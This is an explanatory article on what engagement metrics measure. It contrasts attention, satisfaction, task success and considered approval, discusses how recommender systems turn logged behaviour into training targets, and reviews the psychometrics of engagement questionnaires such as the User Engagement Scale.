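# User engagement as a construct: attention, satisfaction, utility and approval

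## Four things an engagement metric could be measuring

User engagement usually means people's involvement with a website, an app or a chat assistant. Companies track it with engagement metrics, which are numbers computed from logged actions, such as clicks, and how long those actions last. Engineers use the same logs to train recommender systems, the algorithms that pick which posts, songs or videos each person sees. Involvement is a construct, meaning a property that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from observable evidence, called indicators. Intelligence is the textbook example, with test answers as the indicators. Researchers define engagement in several competing ways, and *A practical approach to measuring user engagement* (O'Brien, Cairns and Hall, 2018) describes it as an abstract construct that takes different forms in different settings.

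A person opens a short-video app at nine in the evening and closes it 40 minutes later. The log records the duration, four likes and a new session the next day.

Very different evenings could produce that log. One viewer was so absorbed that she lost track of time and would have guessed that only a quarter of an hour had passed. Another was amused and laughed at most of what came up. A third wanted a recipe for dal, learned one after half an hour of other things, and opened the app again the next day to check the quantities. A fourth regrets the whole evening. He had meant to sleep, but he tapped "like" on a few clips and came back the next day out of habit. Lalmas, O'Brien and Yom-Tov write in *Measuring user engagement* that large studies of web logs are powerful but leave out users' motivation and context.

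All of this can also be true of one person, who might be absorbed and mildly amused in the evening and regret it the next morning. These differences therefore point to four constructs rather than four types of user, and each construct can be high or low on the same evening.

Attention is the time and mental focus a person gives to something, even a video they hate. Absorption is deep attention, in which awareness of time and surroundings fades. Hedonic satisfaction is pleasure felt during use or just after it. Task success means that the person achieved their goal by a standard outside their feelings, such as whether a viewer who wanted a recipe now has one that works. Considered approval means that the person endorses how they used the app, or what it showed them, after reflection and with the relevant information.

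| Construct | Question | When | Who judges | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much time and focus went to the videos? | During the session | An observer with instruments, or the viewer from memory | None of worth, only more or less |
| Hedonic satisfaction | How pleasant was it? | During the session or just after | The viewer | The viewer's own feeling |
| Task success | Did the viewer achieve the goal? | Once someone can check the result | Anyone able to check | The goal itself |
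| Considered approval | Does the viewer endorse having spent the evening this way? | Later, after reflection | The viewer, with relevant information | The viewer's own aims and values |

Task success is a narrower measure than utility, the net benefit of use to the person. It applies only when the person had a goal, and someone who opens an app to pass the time has at most a loose one. It also leaves out what the person gave up to use the app, which utility subtracts. Someone who spends an evening finding a recipe in an app has fully succeeded at the task, but the utility may be zero if they could have found the same recipe within two minutes in a cookbook on their shelf.

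### Two kinds of satisfaction and two kinds of approval

"Satisfaction" can mean the pleasure in the table or evaluative satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how well an experience met their needs or expectations. If the app had never produced the recipe she came for, the viewer might have laughed for 40 minutes and still rated the session poorly. Platform surveys tend to ask for this kind of judgement. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, mention that Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time", and that YouTube asks users to evaluate earlier recommendations. A company that reports high "user satisfaction" has probably asked something closer to this than to "did you enjoy it?", but the only way to know is to read the question.

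"Approval" has a similar problem. A like or a thumbs-up expresses momentary approval, usually of a single item. Four likes for four clips do not add up to approval of the evening, and the viewer who regrets his evening may have meant every one of them. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe how this can happen in terms of meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and also wish that they didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure. A like would accurately record the enjoyment, but not whether the film has the person's considered approval.

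Evaluative satisfaction and considered approval are easy to confuse because both involve a judgement. A user can have the first without the second when the expectation the app met is itself the problem. A person who wanted 40 minutes of distraction and got it can truthfully report that the app met his needs, and still wish, when he thinks about his week, that he spent fewer evenings that way.

Considered approval also depends on when somebody asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a closely related concept, "reflective endorsement", as how much a person still supports a course of events when they judge it by their later preferences. The definition has to specify a time because those preferences keep changing. A person may well judge more harshly at seven the next morning, after too little sleep, than a month later, and it isn't obvious which judgment deserves more weight. The paper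 uses a single time for simplicity and mentions alternatives, such as requiring endorsement throughout a period.

### What people do and what they say they prefer

Economists and philosophers draw a related contrast between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does, and stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest rule for the inference, which is that option X counts as at least as good as option Y if the person chose X when Y was also available. The viewer who spent the evening watching videos could have closed the app and gone to bed after every clip. He didn't, so by this rule each further clip was at least as good for him as going to bed.

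Whether the rule reveals anything about the viewer depends on what a preference is. Many economists accept the behaviourist view that preferences only summarise patterns of choice, so there is no further fact about what the viewer prefers. Mentalists reply that a preference is a state of mind, and that a person's choices also depend on their beliefs. The viewer may have stayed because he wrongly believed that the next clip would be the last, or that the recipe was about to appear, in which case his choice reflects that mistake as well as his preferences. Stated preferences can also be interpreted in two ways, as reports from introspection or as verbal behaviour.

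In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) avoid most of this dispute by asking a more practical question. They distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. We can sometimes reasonably assume that the two coincide, but they list five circumstances that make a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that trade the present against the future. At least two of these fit the 40 minutes. Watching the next clip is a passive choice if it starts by itself, and the evening trades amusement now against sleep and tomorrow's mood.

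Stated preferences are not a safe alternative. "Was that fun?" and "Was that a good use of your evening?" both elicit stated preferences, but they measure different constructs. A snap answer to the second question also falls short of considered approval, because the person may not have thought about it or may not know that 40 minutes went by. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) criticizes research on recommender systems for justifying the systems on the grounds that they satisfy preferences, without a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

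### Reliability and validity

A number can be precise and still be a poor measure of the construct somebody cares about. The social sciences have worked out ways of checking, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, bring them to computer science. They begin with height. Each reading is the true height plus an error,

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \varepsilon_n,$$

and if the ruler has no systematic bias, the errors cancel out over many readings. Socioeconomic status has no ruler. The simplest method uses income as a proxy, which amounts to assuming that status and income are the same quantity. An artist with a fortune and a low income shows where that assumption fails. Reading 40 minutes of viewing as 40 minutes' worth of enjoyment is an assumption of the same kind. Averaging over a million evenings will not repair it, because the trouble does not come from random error in the clock.

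A measurement is reliable if it stays the same when the thing measured stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score was unreliable. Session timers are very reliable if they only have to measure session length.

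Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct its users claim it captures. Several kinds of evidence can support it.

Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other, already trusted measures of the same construct. If viewing time measured pleasure, longer sessions should go with higher ratings of fun on a sound questionnaire given straight afterwards. The other measures must already be trusted because minutes, likes and return visits might agree closely with one another and still all mismeasure pleasure in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement among poorly validated measures gives a false sense of security.

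A measure has discriminant validity if it does not vary with other constructs more than the real relationship between the constructs justifies. Stray and colleagues give the example of dwell time, the time a person spends on an item. If older users read more slowly than younger ones, their dwell times will be longer at every level of satisfaction, so a company that treats dwell time as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues observe that time on task may indicate either engagement or disorientation and frustration.

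A measure has predictive validity if it helps to predict other things that should be related to the construct but were not used to make the measure. For example, height should predict weight to some extent, so a supposed measure of height that didn't help to predict weight would be suspect. Machine-learning engineers usually run a different test, which checks whether a model predicts new data of the kind it learned from. If a model forecasts tomorrow's viewing time very accurately from today's, then viewing time is predictable, but it may not measure pleasure or anything else of interest.

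### Effects of a construct and ingredients of one

Sets of indicators also differ in whether the construct influences the indicators or the reverse. Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025) explain this with two health questionnaires in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*. The PHQ-9 has nine items, all intended to measure the severity of depression. The usual assumption is that depression causes the answers, so the items are reflective indicators. The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. If we take these to make up health-related quality of life, they are formative indicators, and the items influence the construct.

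Reflective indicators are interchangeable in principle, so dropping one loses some accuracy but doesn't change the construct, whereas dropping pain from a measure of quality of life changes what "quality of life" means. *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* identifies a confusion between these two kinds of indicator in statistical models of a questionnaire about intensive care. The models treated the items as effects of satisfaction, when most of them are better understood as contributing to it.

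Are the minutes, the likes and the return visit effects of a single inner state called engagement? If so, each one follows the pattern

$$y_k = \lambda_k \eta + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the hidden state, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly it shows up in signal $k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is everything else that affects the signal. The signals should then tend to rise and fall together because of $\eta$. There is good reason to doubt a single common cause. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts because they are angry, click on items to find out more about them, and watch addictive videos out of temptation.

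The alternative is that engagement is a composite, a score that somebody constructs by adding up components with chosen weights:

$$c = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3.$$

The components of a composite don't have to correlate, but changing the weights or leaving out the likes changes what the score means. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, argues that statistical fit cannot settle whether a metric reflects an underlying state or is a composite, because indicators can correlate for reasons unrelated to a common cause. In the video app, for example, a 40-minute session contains more chances to tap "like" than a four-minute one. Most engagement metrics that combine several signals are composites in practice, whatever their users believe about an underlying state.

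### From a log to a training target

A behavioural signal becomes a training target when engineers ask a model to predict it. The platform logs each video it showed and what the viewer then did, such as watching to the end, liking or sharing. The model learns from these records to estimate how likely a given viewer is to respond in each way to a video they have not yet seen. When somebody opens the app, the system gathers candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand, and ranks them by a score. Stray and colleagues describe the usual score as a weighted combination or other function of the predicted probabilities, plus other signals such as the credibility of the source. Leaving those other signals aside, the weighted version is

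$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{response}_k \mid \text{viewer, video, context}).$$

Somebody has to choose the weights, which determine how much a like counts relative to a click or a share. The procedure assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, an assumption that *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls imperfect. Standard evaluations do little to test this assumption because, as *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes, the usual accuracy measures treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. Engineers can use survey answers as targets instead, but platforms survey only a very small fraction of their users, and behavioural signals are many orders of magnitude more plentiful.

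## How different disciplines define engagement

Clicks and minutes in a platform's logs measure only behaviour, but most researchers who study engagement think it also involves thought and feeling. They usually divide it into three dimensions. Behavioural engagement is what people do, such as going to class or opening an app. Cognitive engagement is roughly the attention and mental effort they give the activity, and affective engagement is how they feel about it. Researchers who study workers, pupils, customers and patients all use some version of this division, but they include different things in each dimension, partly because they want to use engagement to predict different outcomes.

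### Work and school

According to Schaufeli's *What is Engagement?* (2013), the first scholarly article on engagement at work was William Kahn's *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work* (1990). Kahn interviewed and observed architects and counsellors at a summer camp. He described engagement as the "harnessing of organization members' selves to their work roles", meaning that engaged people put themselves into a job physically, cognitively and emotionally. He thought people do this when they find the work meaningful, feel safe enough to be themselves, and have energy to spare.

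By 2013 most academic studies of work engagement used the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, a questionnaire that measures a state of mind. In *The Measurement of Engagement and Burnout*, Schaufeli, Salanova and colleagues (2002) tested an early version on 314 Spanish students and 619 employees. They think of engagement as the opposite of burnout and give it three components. Vigour is energy, resilience and willingness to make an effort ("At my work, I feel bursting with energy"). Dedication is a sense of significance, enthusiasm and pride ("My job inspires me"). Absorption means losing track of time and finding it hard to stop working.

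Schaufeli treats vigour, dedication and absorption, the three dimensions of the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, as the physical, emotional and cognitive parts of engagement. Vigour is the closest of the three to a behavioural dimension, but apart from a couple of items on persistence, its items measure how energetic people feel.

Employers care about engagement mostly because they expect engaged people to work better and stay longer. Schaufeli cites a meta-analysis in which engagement predicted performance even after controlling for job satisfaction, job involvement and commitment to the organisation. In another meta-analysis, engagement was only moderately linked to the intention to quit.

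*School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004) reviewed research on pupils, where the hope was that engagement could counter declining motivation and achievement. In O'Brien and colleagues' summary, the review divides engagement into three types. Behavioural engagement means taking part in academic, social and extracurricular activities, which makes pupils less likely to drop out. Emotional engagement covers good and bad reactions to teachers, classmates and so on, and cognitive engagement is the effort pupils are willing to make to master ideas and skills. The review therefore treats willingness to make an effort as cognitive, whereas the Utrecht scale puts it under vigour.

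According to Appleton and colleagues, researchers who study schools have reached little consensus on how to define engagement. They mention a 1985 review that found only two studies using the term. One of these defined engagement as participation but inferred it from signs of disengagement.

### Customers and patients

Marketing researchers, notably Roderick Brodie and Linda Hollebeek, apply the three dimensions to customers' relationships with brands. A customer can think about a brand, feel attached to it, and spend time and effort on it, and companies hope this will make the customer loyal.

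In health, the product is a means of supporting a health behaviour. *Psychometric Evaluation of the TWente Engagement with Ehealth Technologies Scale (TWEETS)* (Kelders, Kip and Greeff, 2020) points out that engagement with a shopping website involves only the website, whereas a health app also has to engage people in a behaviour away from the screen. Someone who often checks a step counter but rarely walks is engaged with the app but not with walking. *Understanding Health Behavior Technology Engagement* (Cole-Lewis, Ezeanochie and Turgiss, 2019) calls engagement with the health behaviour "Big E" and treats it as something researchers must measure separately.

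In *Conceptualising engagement with digital behaviour change interventions* (2016), Perski, Blandford and colleagues reviewed 117 studies and found that definitions of engagement varied by discipline. Computer scientists, many of whom worked on entertainment and usability, usually meant a subjective experience similar to flow, a state of focused attention and enjoyment. Behavioural scientists, who had noticed that many people download a health app but few keep using it, usually meant how much people use a product. Perski and colleagues combine the two, defining engagement as the extent of use (how long, how often, over what period and how much of the content) together with an experience of attention, interest and affect. They expect engagement to predict whether people make the change an app is designed for, such as quitting smoking or losing weight.

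### Engagement as a process

These definitions mostly describe how engaged somebody is. *What is user engagement?* (O'Brien and Toms, 2008) also describes how engagement with technology starts and stops. Its framework draws on a literature review and interviews with online shoppers, learners, searchers and gamers.

The framework has four stages. For the viewer who stayed up with the short-video app, the point of engagement is whatever gets him to start watching, such as a clip that catches his eye. A period of sustained engagement follows. Disengagement comes when he gets tired or his phone rings, and he may re-engage later that evening or the next day.

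*What is user engagement?* also lists nine attributes of an engaging experience: challenge, positive affect, endurability, aesthetic and sensory appeal, attention, feedback, variety or novelty, interactivity, and perceived control. Endurability means that people feel the experience was a success and are willing to repeat or recommend it. The attributes vary in importance as a person moves through the stages of engagement. For example, a game's appearance might attract a player who then stays for the challenge.

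Some proposed components of engagement look more like causes of it. O'Brien and colleagues mention an older questionnaire by Webster and Ho, who counted attention, curiosity and interest as engagement but treated challenge, control, feedback and variety as influences on it. Kelders and colleagues similarly object to questionnaires that include visual appeal and usability. Their objection is reasonable, since people can spend whole nights on ugly websites and find beautiful ones dull.

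*What is User Engagement?*, a systematic review of 241 research articles, found significant inconsistencies among definitions of engagement in human-computer interaction. It recommends using "user engagement" as a label for a category, at least until a more systematic framework exists, and measuring specific aspects of engagement instead of treating it as one construct.

### Are the three dimensions separate?

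Factor analysis can partly test whether behaviour, thought and feeling are separate dimensions of engagement. It estimates how many underlying variables, or factors, would explain which questionnaire answers rise and fall together. If the three dimensions are separate, three factors should fit the answers better than one.

A three-factor model fit the Utrecht scale best, but only slightly. After allowing for measurement error, Schaufeli and colleagues estimated that vigour and absorption correlated at 0.98 among the students and 0.93 among the employees. Merging these two factors made the fit significantly worse on a standard test, but with more than 900 respondents that test can detect very small differences, and other measures of fit hardly changed. Mills and colleagues mention later studies of the scale that failed to find three factors or recommended a single score.

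The Twente scale, TWEETS, is a more direct test because Kelders and colleagues wrote three questions for each dimension. The behavioural questions ask whether the app is part of the person's daily routine, is easy to use, and can be used as often as they need. The cognitive questions ask whether it helps them work on their goal, motivates them, and gives them insight into what they do. The affective questions ask whether they enjoy the app, enjoy seeing their progress, and feel that the app fits them as a person.

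In the test, 288 people, mostly students, answered the questions after a day, a week and two weeks of using a step counter app. One factor fitted best each time, although it explained only 30% to 42% of the variation in the answers. Researchers who use TWEETS may therefore report a single score. *Program evaluation of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral treatments for anxiety and depression*, for example, reports the average of all nine answers.

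Kelders and colleagues suggest several explanations. Engagement might have only one component, though they are reluctant to accept this without more research. The dimensions might overlap, since someone who enjoys seeing their progress may also find it motivating. Three questions per dimension may be too few to detect three factors. Behaviour might also result from thought and feeling, because people make a routine of an app they find useful and fun.

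All nine questions are favourable statements about the app, so somebody who likes it may simply agree with all of them. After two weeks, the scores correlated at 0.77 with a separate measure of enjoyment.

The single factor doesn't show that use belongs with thought and feeling, because none of the scale's questions is about how much people used the app. Kelders and colleagues asked about frequency of use separately, and people's answers correlated with the scale at only 0.08, 0.24 and 0.04 on the three occasions. People who opened the app every day scored higher than people who missed days, but few missed any.

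The Digital Behavior Change Intervention Engagement Scale covers amount of use as well as experience. In *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of the Digital Behavior Change Intervention Engagement Scale*, Perski (2019) tested it on 147 excessive drinkers in the UK, who received a small payment to download and explore an app called Drink Less. Eight questions were about experience, such as interest, focus and enjoyment. The other two were about how many minutes people had spent on the app and which parts they had visited. Perski expected five factors but, after dropping four questions that didn't fit, found two, one for experience and one for use. The two scores were almost unrelated (r = 0.15). An earlier test had found a single factor, but fewer than 5% of eligible users had answered, and they were unusually engaged.

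Some of the gap between experience and use may come from people misremembering how long they used the app. Their estimates barely correlated with the app's records (r = 0.10), while recorded time correlated modestly with interest (0.31) and focus (0.28). But when Perski replaced the remembered figures with recorded ones, a two-factor model still fitted best. The sample was well short of the 250 people Perski wanted, so the result needs replication, but it is still better evidence on this question than TWEETS can provide.

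### Is behaviour part of engagement or a result of it?

Schaufeli treats engagement as a psychological state that factors such as autonomy and feedback help to produce, and that in turn improves performance. His main argument is that the state and the behaviour don't always occur together. An employee can feel engaged but show no initiative because the job doesn't allow it. Kelders and colleagues describe similar cases with health apps. One person finds an app very helpful but only needs it once a week, although the developers intended daily use. Another opens it every day because a therapist asked them to. If use counted towards engagement, the second person might well be rated as more engaged, which seems wrong.

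The argument for including behaviour is that engagement means taking part in something as well as having feelings about it. A pupil who loves history but never goes to class or opens a book is not engaged in school in any ordinary sense. In Kahn's definition, too, engaged workers express themselves by doing their jobs. Health researchers make the more practical argument that an app's exercises can only help people who reach them, so the amount of use is a rough measure of the dose. In the interviews behind TWEETS, behavioural engagement was more about having an easy routine than about frequent use for engaged users, which suggests a compromise.

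*Mapping the Process of Engagement With Digital Health Interventions* (Milne-Ives, Homer and colleagues, 2025) maps the links between the components of engagement using 39 interviews from studies of three health tools. Such interviews can suggest which component leads to which, but not how strong the effects are.

Anyone reading a usage log has to choose whether to treat use as a formative indicator, meaning a component of engagement, or as a reflective indicator, meaning one of its effects.

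Either definition can work if researchers use it consistently. Their reasoning becomes circular when they define engagement partly by use and then cite engagement to explain use. For example, they might say that someone opens an app every day because she is highly engaged, when their evidence for her engagement is that she opens it every day.

Combining use with other things makes the circle harder to see but doesn't remove it. Let $U$ be a person's amount of use and $X$ the quality of their experience, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and suppose that the two are completely unrelated. If a researcher defines engagement as $E = U + X$, then

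$$\operatorname{corr}(E, U) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(U + X,\, U)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(U + X)\,\operatorname{Var}(U)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

If the definition of engagement includes use, engagement can appear to predict use strongly even when experience has no effect, because the correlation comes entirely from counting use on both sides. Some business definitions have the same problem. Schaufeli quotes the consulting firm Hewitt, which defined engaged employees as people who speak well of the organisation, want to stay, and put in extra time and effort. If a survey then finds that engaged employees work harder, the finding is partly true by definition.

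Predicting later use is less circular because the two measurements are separate. In Perski's study, 46% of participants logged in again in the 14 days after their first session, and total scores from that session predicted who did. That could be just because the total includes early use, and people who use an app a lot at first tend to come back. Of the total's two parts, the questions about experience predicted a return, but the questions about use did not. Recorded time also predicted a return, though, and adding experience to the recorded measures raised the explained variance only from 15.9% to 21.1%.

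Kelders and colleagues argue that a measure of engagement should predict outcomes, such as a change in behaviour, rather than use. Scores on their TWEETS scale after one day with a step counter explained 16% of the variation in whether people thought, at two weeks, that it had changed their behaviour. This avoids the circularity of testing a measure of engagement against use, but the outcome was a single question answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the study did not count steps.

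## Measuring engagement by questionnaire: the User Engagement Scale

The User Engagement Scale is a questionnaire about what it was like to use a website, an app or another digital system. People rate statements such as "I was absorbed in this experience" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers have given all or part of it to people using search engines, news sites, games and social networks. O'Brien and colleagues mention a review of more than forty publications reporting such studies.

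### From 459 statements to 31

O'Brien and Toms describe how they built the scale in *The development and evaluation of a survey to measure user engagement* (2010). They wanted it to cover the attributes of engagement in their earlier process model, such as attention, novelty and challenge. They collected 459 candidate statements, 109 from existing questionnaires and 350 from interviews with people who shop, search, play or learn online. An outside researcher judged whether each statement fitted its attribute and was worth keeping, which cut the list to 186. Two small pretests then reduced it to 123.

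In May 2007, 440 people rated the 123 statements, thinking of the last time they had shopped online, though some left questions blank. O'Brien and Toms dropped most statements with an average rating above 4, since these do little to tell people apart. They also dropped statements whose ratings didn't correlate with those of the others on the same attribute. That left 49, which they cut to 31 with the help of factor analysis.

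Researchers use factor analysis to look for the few underlying factors that explain people's answers. An item's loading on a factor measures how strongly the item is related to that factor. If there is only one factor, it accounts for 9% of the variation in an item with a loading of 0.3 (0.3² = 0.09).

O'Brien and Toms found six factors. Focused attention (seven items) covers absorption and losing track of time. Perceived usability (eight) covers frustration, effort and control, and aesthetics (five) covers how the site looks. Endurability (five) covers whether the experience was a success and whether the person would recommend it. Novelty (three) covers curiosity and interest, and felt involvement (three) covers being drawn in and having fun. Challenge, control and feedback didn't form separate factors, and their remaining items became part of perceived usability.

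For a second survey, an online bookseller emailed 10,000 people who had bought something in the previous three months, and 802 completed the questionnaire. O'Brien and Toms concluded that the results supported the six factors, although answers to the three novelty items correlated poorly with one another. The survey missed visitors who left without buying, who are probably the people a designer would most like to hear from.

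### Six factors or four?

Several later studies found four factors rather than six, so O'Brien and colleagues re-analysed both surveys in 2018 with newer statistical methods. They estimated how much of the variation in answers different numbers of factors explained.

| Factors in the model | General shoppers (427 people) | Bookshop customers (nearly 800) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 50% |
| Four | 49% | 56% |
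| Six | 34% | 33% |

Six factors explain less of the variance than one, although extra factors normally explain more. This is probably because the models allowed factors to correlate, and the usual way of adding up explained variance leaves out what correlated factors share. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide, but other results also count against six factors. Among the general shoppers, none of the three involvement items loaded above 0.3 on any of the six factors, and the usability items split into two groups. Parallel analysis, which compares the data with random numbers to estimate how many factors are more than noise, suggested four factors in both surveys.

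The evidence for a single underlying factor depends on the sample. Among the bookshop customers, 30 of the 31 items loaded on it. The exception was an item about continuing to shop out of curiosity, perhaps because these customers had come to buy a book. Among the general shoppers, only one of the seven attention items loaded on it above 0.3. Their absorption apparently had little to do with the other things that made a shopping trip good or bad, which makes sense if they only wanted to buy a particular product.

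The two surveys didn't produce the same four factors, either. Among the general shoppers, most of the novelty items grouped with the attention items, and the involvement items grouped with the usability items. Among the bookshop customers, attention, usability and aesthetics were clear factors, but the fourth factor was weak. O'Brien and colleagues combined endurability, novelty and involvement into one subscale called reward, because their items all seemed to be about valuing the experience. The reward subscale is therefore based partly on a judgement about what the items mean, whereas the other three have good statistical support.

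### The short form

O'Brien and colleagues also picked three items from each subscale to make a 12-item short form, which takes five to ten minutes. They measured reliability with omega, a statistic that estimates how much of the variation in a subscale's scores comes from what its items have in common. A value of 1 would mean no random error. *The development and validation of the Immersion Experience Questionnaire Short Form (IEQ-SF)* (Cutting, Aung and Perrett, 2025) presents a short form of a 31-item questionnaire on immersion in games.

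| Subscale | Long form, bookshop customers | Short form, bookshop customers | Short form, book searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Perceived usability | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetic appeal | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Reward | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The book searchers were 344 people in a series of experiments with a catalogue of about 1.5 million books. In one task they browsed until they got bored, as if they were waiting for a friend. In another they chose five books for a month on a desert island. Their short-form scores correlated at between 0.69 and 0.85 with their scores on the remaining long-form items, so the short form is a good substitute for the long one. These correlations only compare one part of a questionnaire with the rest of it, so they aren't evidence that either form measures engagement.

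In the same data, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a factor common to all the items accounted for 45% of the variance, and that adding a specific factor for each subscale raised this to 88%. The answers share a common factor, but nearly half of the explained variance is specific to individual subscales.

Anyone who uses the long form should check which version they have. The version printed in the 2018 paper has only 30 items because it omits the statement about feeling interested in the experience, which the short form includes.

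### What the subscales measure

| Subscale | Short-form items | Closest construct |
|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | Losing oneself, time slipping away, being absorbed | Attention, specifically remembered absorption |
| Perceived usability | Frustration, confusion, finding the system taxing | Hedonic satisfaction, as an absence of unpleasant feelings; indirectly, task success |
| Aesthetic appeal | An attractive system that appeals to the senses | Hedonic satisfaction, but only with how the system looks or feels |
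| Reward | A worthwhile, rewarding and interesting experience | Evaluative satisfaction, with some hedonic satisfaction |

The scale measures attention most directly, though it relies on people's memory of being absorbed and doesn't record how long they spent. It captures surprisingly little about enjoyment. The long form includes the statement "This experience was fun", but O'Brien and colleagues left it out of the short form because fun doesn't always indicate engagement. The short form therefore leaves respondents no obvious place to report that they had fun.

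None of the subscales verifies task success. The long form asks people whether they consider the experience a success and whether they were unable to do things they needed to do, but they can be wrong about both. A viewer who has just watched a recipe for dal may honestly report success and find out the next day that the quantities were off. *Juicy or Dry?* handles this better in an experiment on infographics, by using the short form for engagement and measuring separately how much information people retained. <br>

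None of them measures considered approval either. "Worthwhile" comes closest, because answering it means judging the use of one's time. But people usually answer straight after the session, before they have had time to reflect.

### How two opposite experiences get the same score

On the short form, researchers first reverse the answers to the usability items, which are all complaints. An answer $r$ becomes $6 - r$, so strong agreement that the system was frustrating counts as 1 rather than 5. They then average the three items in each subscale. Because the subscales are equally long, the overall score is just the mean of the four:

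$$\text{overall} = \frac{\text{attention} + \text{usability} + \text{aesthetics} + \text{reward}}{4}.$$

Suppose that two people fill in the questionnaire, and that their usability scores are already reversed.

| Respondent | Attention | Usability | Aesthetics | Reward | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |

Respondent A was absorbed in something good-looking but didn't find it worthwhile. Respondent B was hardly absorbed but found the experience very rewarding, perhaps because he got what he came for and left. A designer who saw only the two overall scores would think they had the same experience.

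A third person could also score 3.5 by ticking "agree" twelve times without reading the questions. This gives 4 for attention, aesthetics and reward, and 2 for usability after reversal. Somebody who ticks "strongly agree" throughout averages 4. Reversing the scores for the three complaints therefore only partly corrects for people's tendency to agree, since the other nine statements are favourable.

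Leaving the usability answers unreversed also causes problems. Respondent B's raw usability answers average 2, and using that number would lower his overall score to 3.0. *When Avatars Have Personality* (2025), a study of AI-driven avatars for training doctors, reports "very high" usability with a mean of 1.67. The paper mentions that the scale is reversed, but a reader who compares 1.67 with its 4.83 for reward could easily misread it. The conventional score would be 6 − 1.67 = 4.33.

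The scale has no norms, so researchers cannot say in general whether a score of 3.5 is high. O'Brien and colleagues let researchers decide what level is adequate for a particular application. They allow an overall score but warn against ignoring the separate dimensions.

### News sites and webcasts

In *An empirical evaluation of the User Engagement Scale (UES)*, O'Brien and Cairns (2015) tested whether the scale can detect differences between online news sources and formats. After a pilot with 30 people, they asked British computing students to find three stories they could talk about at a social gathering. Of the 91 students in the analysis, 50 used the BBC's website, which most of them knew, and 41 used the International Herald Tribune's. The BBC site scored higher for aesthetics (3.7 against 2.7) and usability (4.4 against 4.1), while attention scores were almost the same (2.7 and 2.8).

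In their third study, 83 people followed the same two technology stories as video, audio, a transcript or a narrative text. Aesthetics scores again differed a lot, from 4.9 for video to 2.8 for the transcript on a seven-point scale. Attention scores ranged only from 3.67 to 4.17, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

We'd expect these results if the news itself holds people's attention and the presentation mainly affects how nice it looks. But the study had only about 20 people per format, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in attention. It does support O'Brien and Cairns's advice to look at the subscales, because a single overall score would have hidden where the formats differed.

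The original factors held up less well when O'Brien and Toms (2010), in *Is there a Universal Instrument for Measuring Interactive Information Retrieval?*, gave the questionnaire to 90 students using recorded lectures. The students had about 70 minutes to learn an unfamiliar webcast system, summarise one presentation and look up facts in another. To get a clean set of factors, O'Brien and Toms discarded 12 items, including all three on felt involvement. The remaining usability items split into two factors, one for negative feelings such as frustration and one for how demanding the work was. Usability was unrelated to attention (r = −0.13). They suggest that the new system was too challenging for people to become absorbed in it, and they concede that the results cast doubt on a universal questionnaire. Because so many items were discarded, the six factors in the final analysis are only weak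 support for the original six.

Some items don't make sense in a laboratory. The item "This experience did not work out the way I had planned" makes sense for someone who went shopping, but participants in an experiment may have had no plan. It caused problems in two of the news studies and with the book searchers.

In the third news study, this statement also grouped with the usability items, although it was meant to measure endurability. It is the only negatively worded item outside the usability subscale, so the usability factor may partly reflect negative wording. Wording can't fully explain the factor, though, because the favourable item about feeling in control also loaded strongly with usability among the bookshop customers.

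### Comparisons with behaviour and physiology

The scale agrees fairly well with other questionnaires. O'Brien and colleagues report that its attention scores correlate with measures of flow and cognitive absorption, and its usability scores with other usability questionnaires. These correlations are evidence of convergent validity, but some of the agreement may come from asking the same people similar questions in the same way.

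Comparisons of the scale with behaviour and physiology have had mixed results. In a video game study cited by O'Brien and Cairns, the scale and a flow questionnaire together explained only 11% of the variation in the highest level players reached. The scale may still have measured engagement correctly, since a skilled player can do well while bored. Physiological arousal can come from either engagement or frustration, so high arousal with a low attention score doesn't necessarily mean the questionnaire is wrong.

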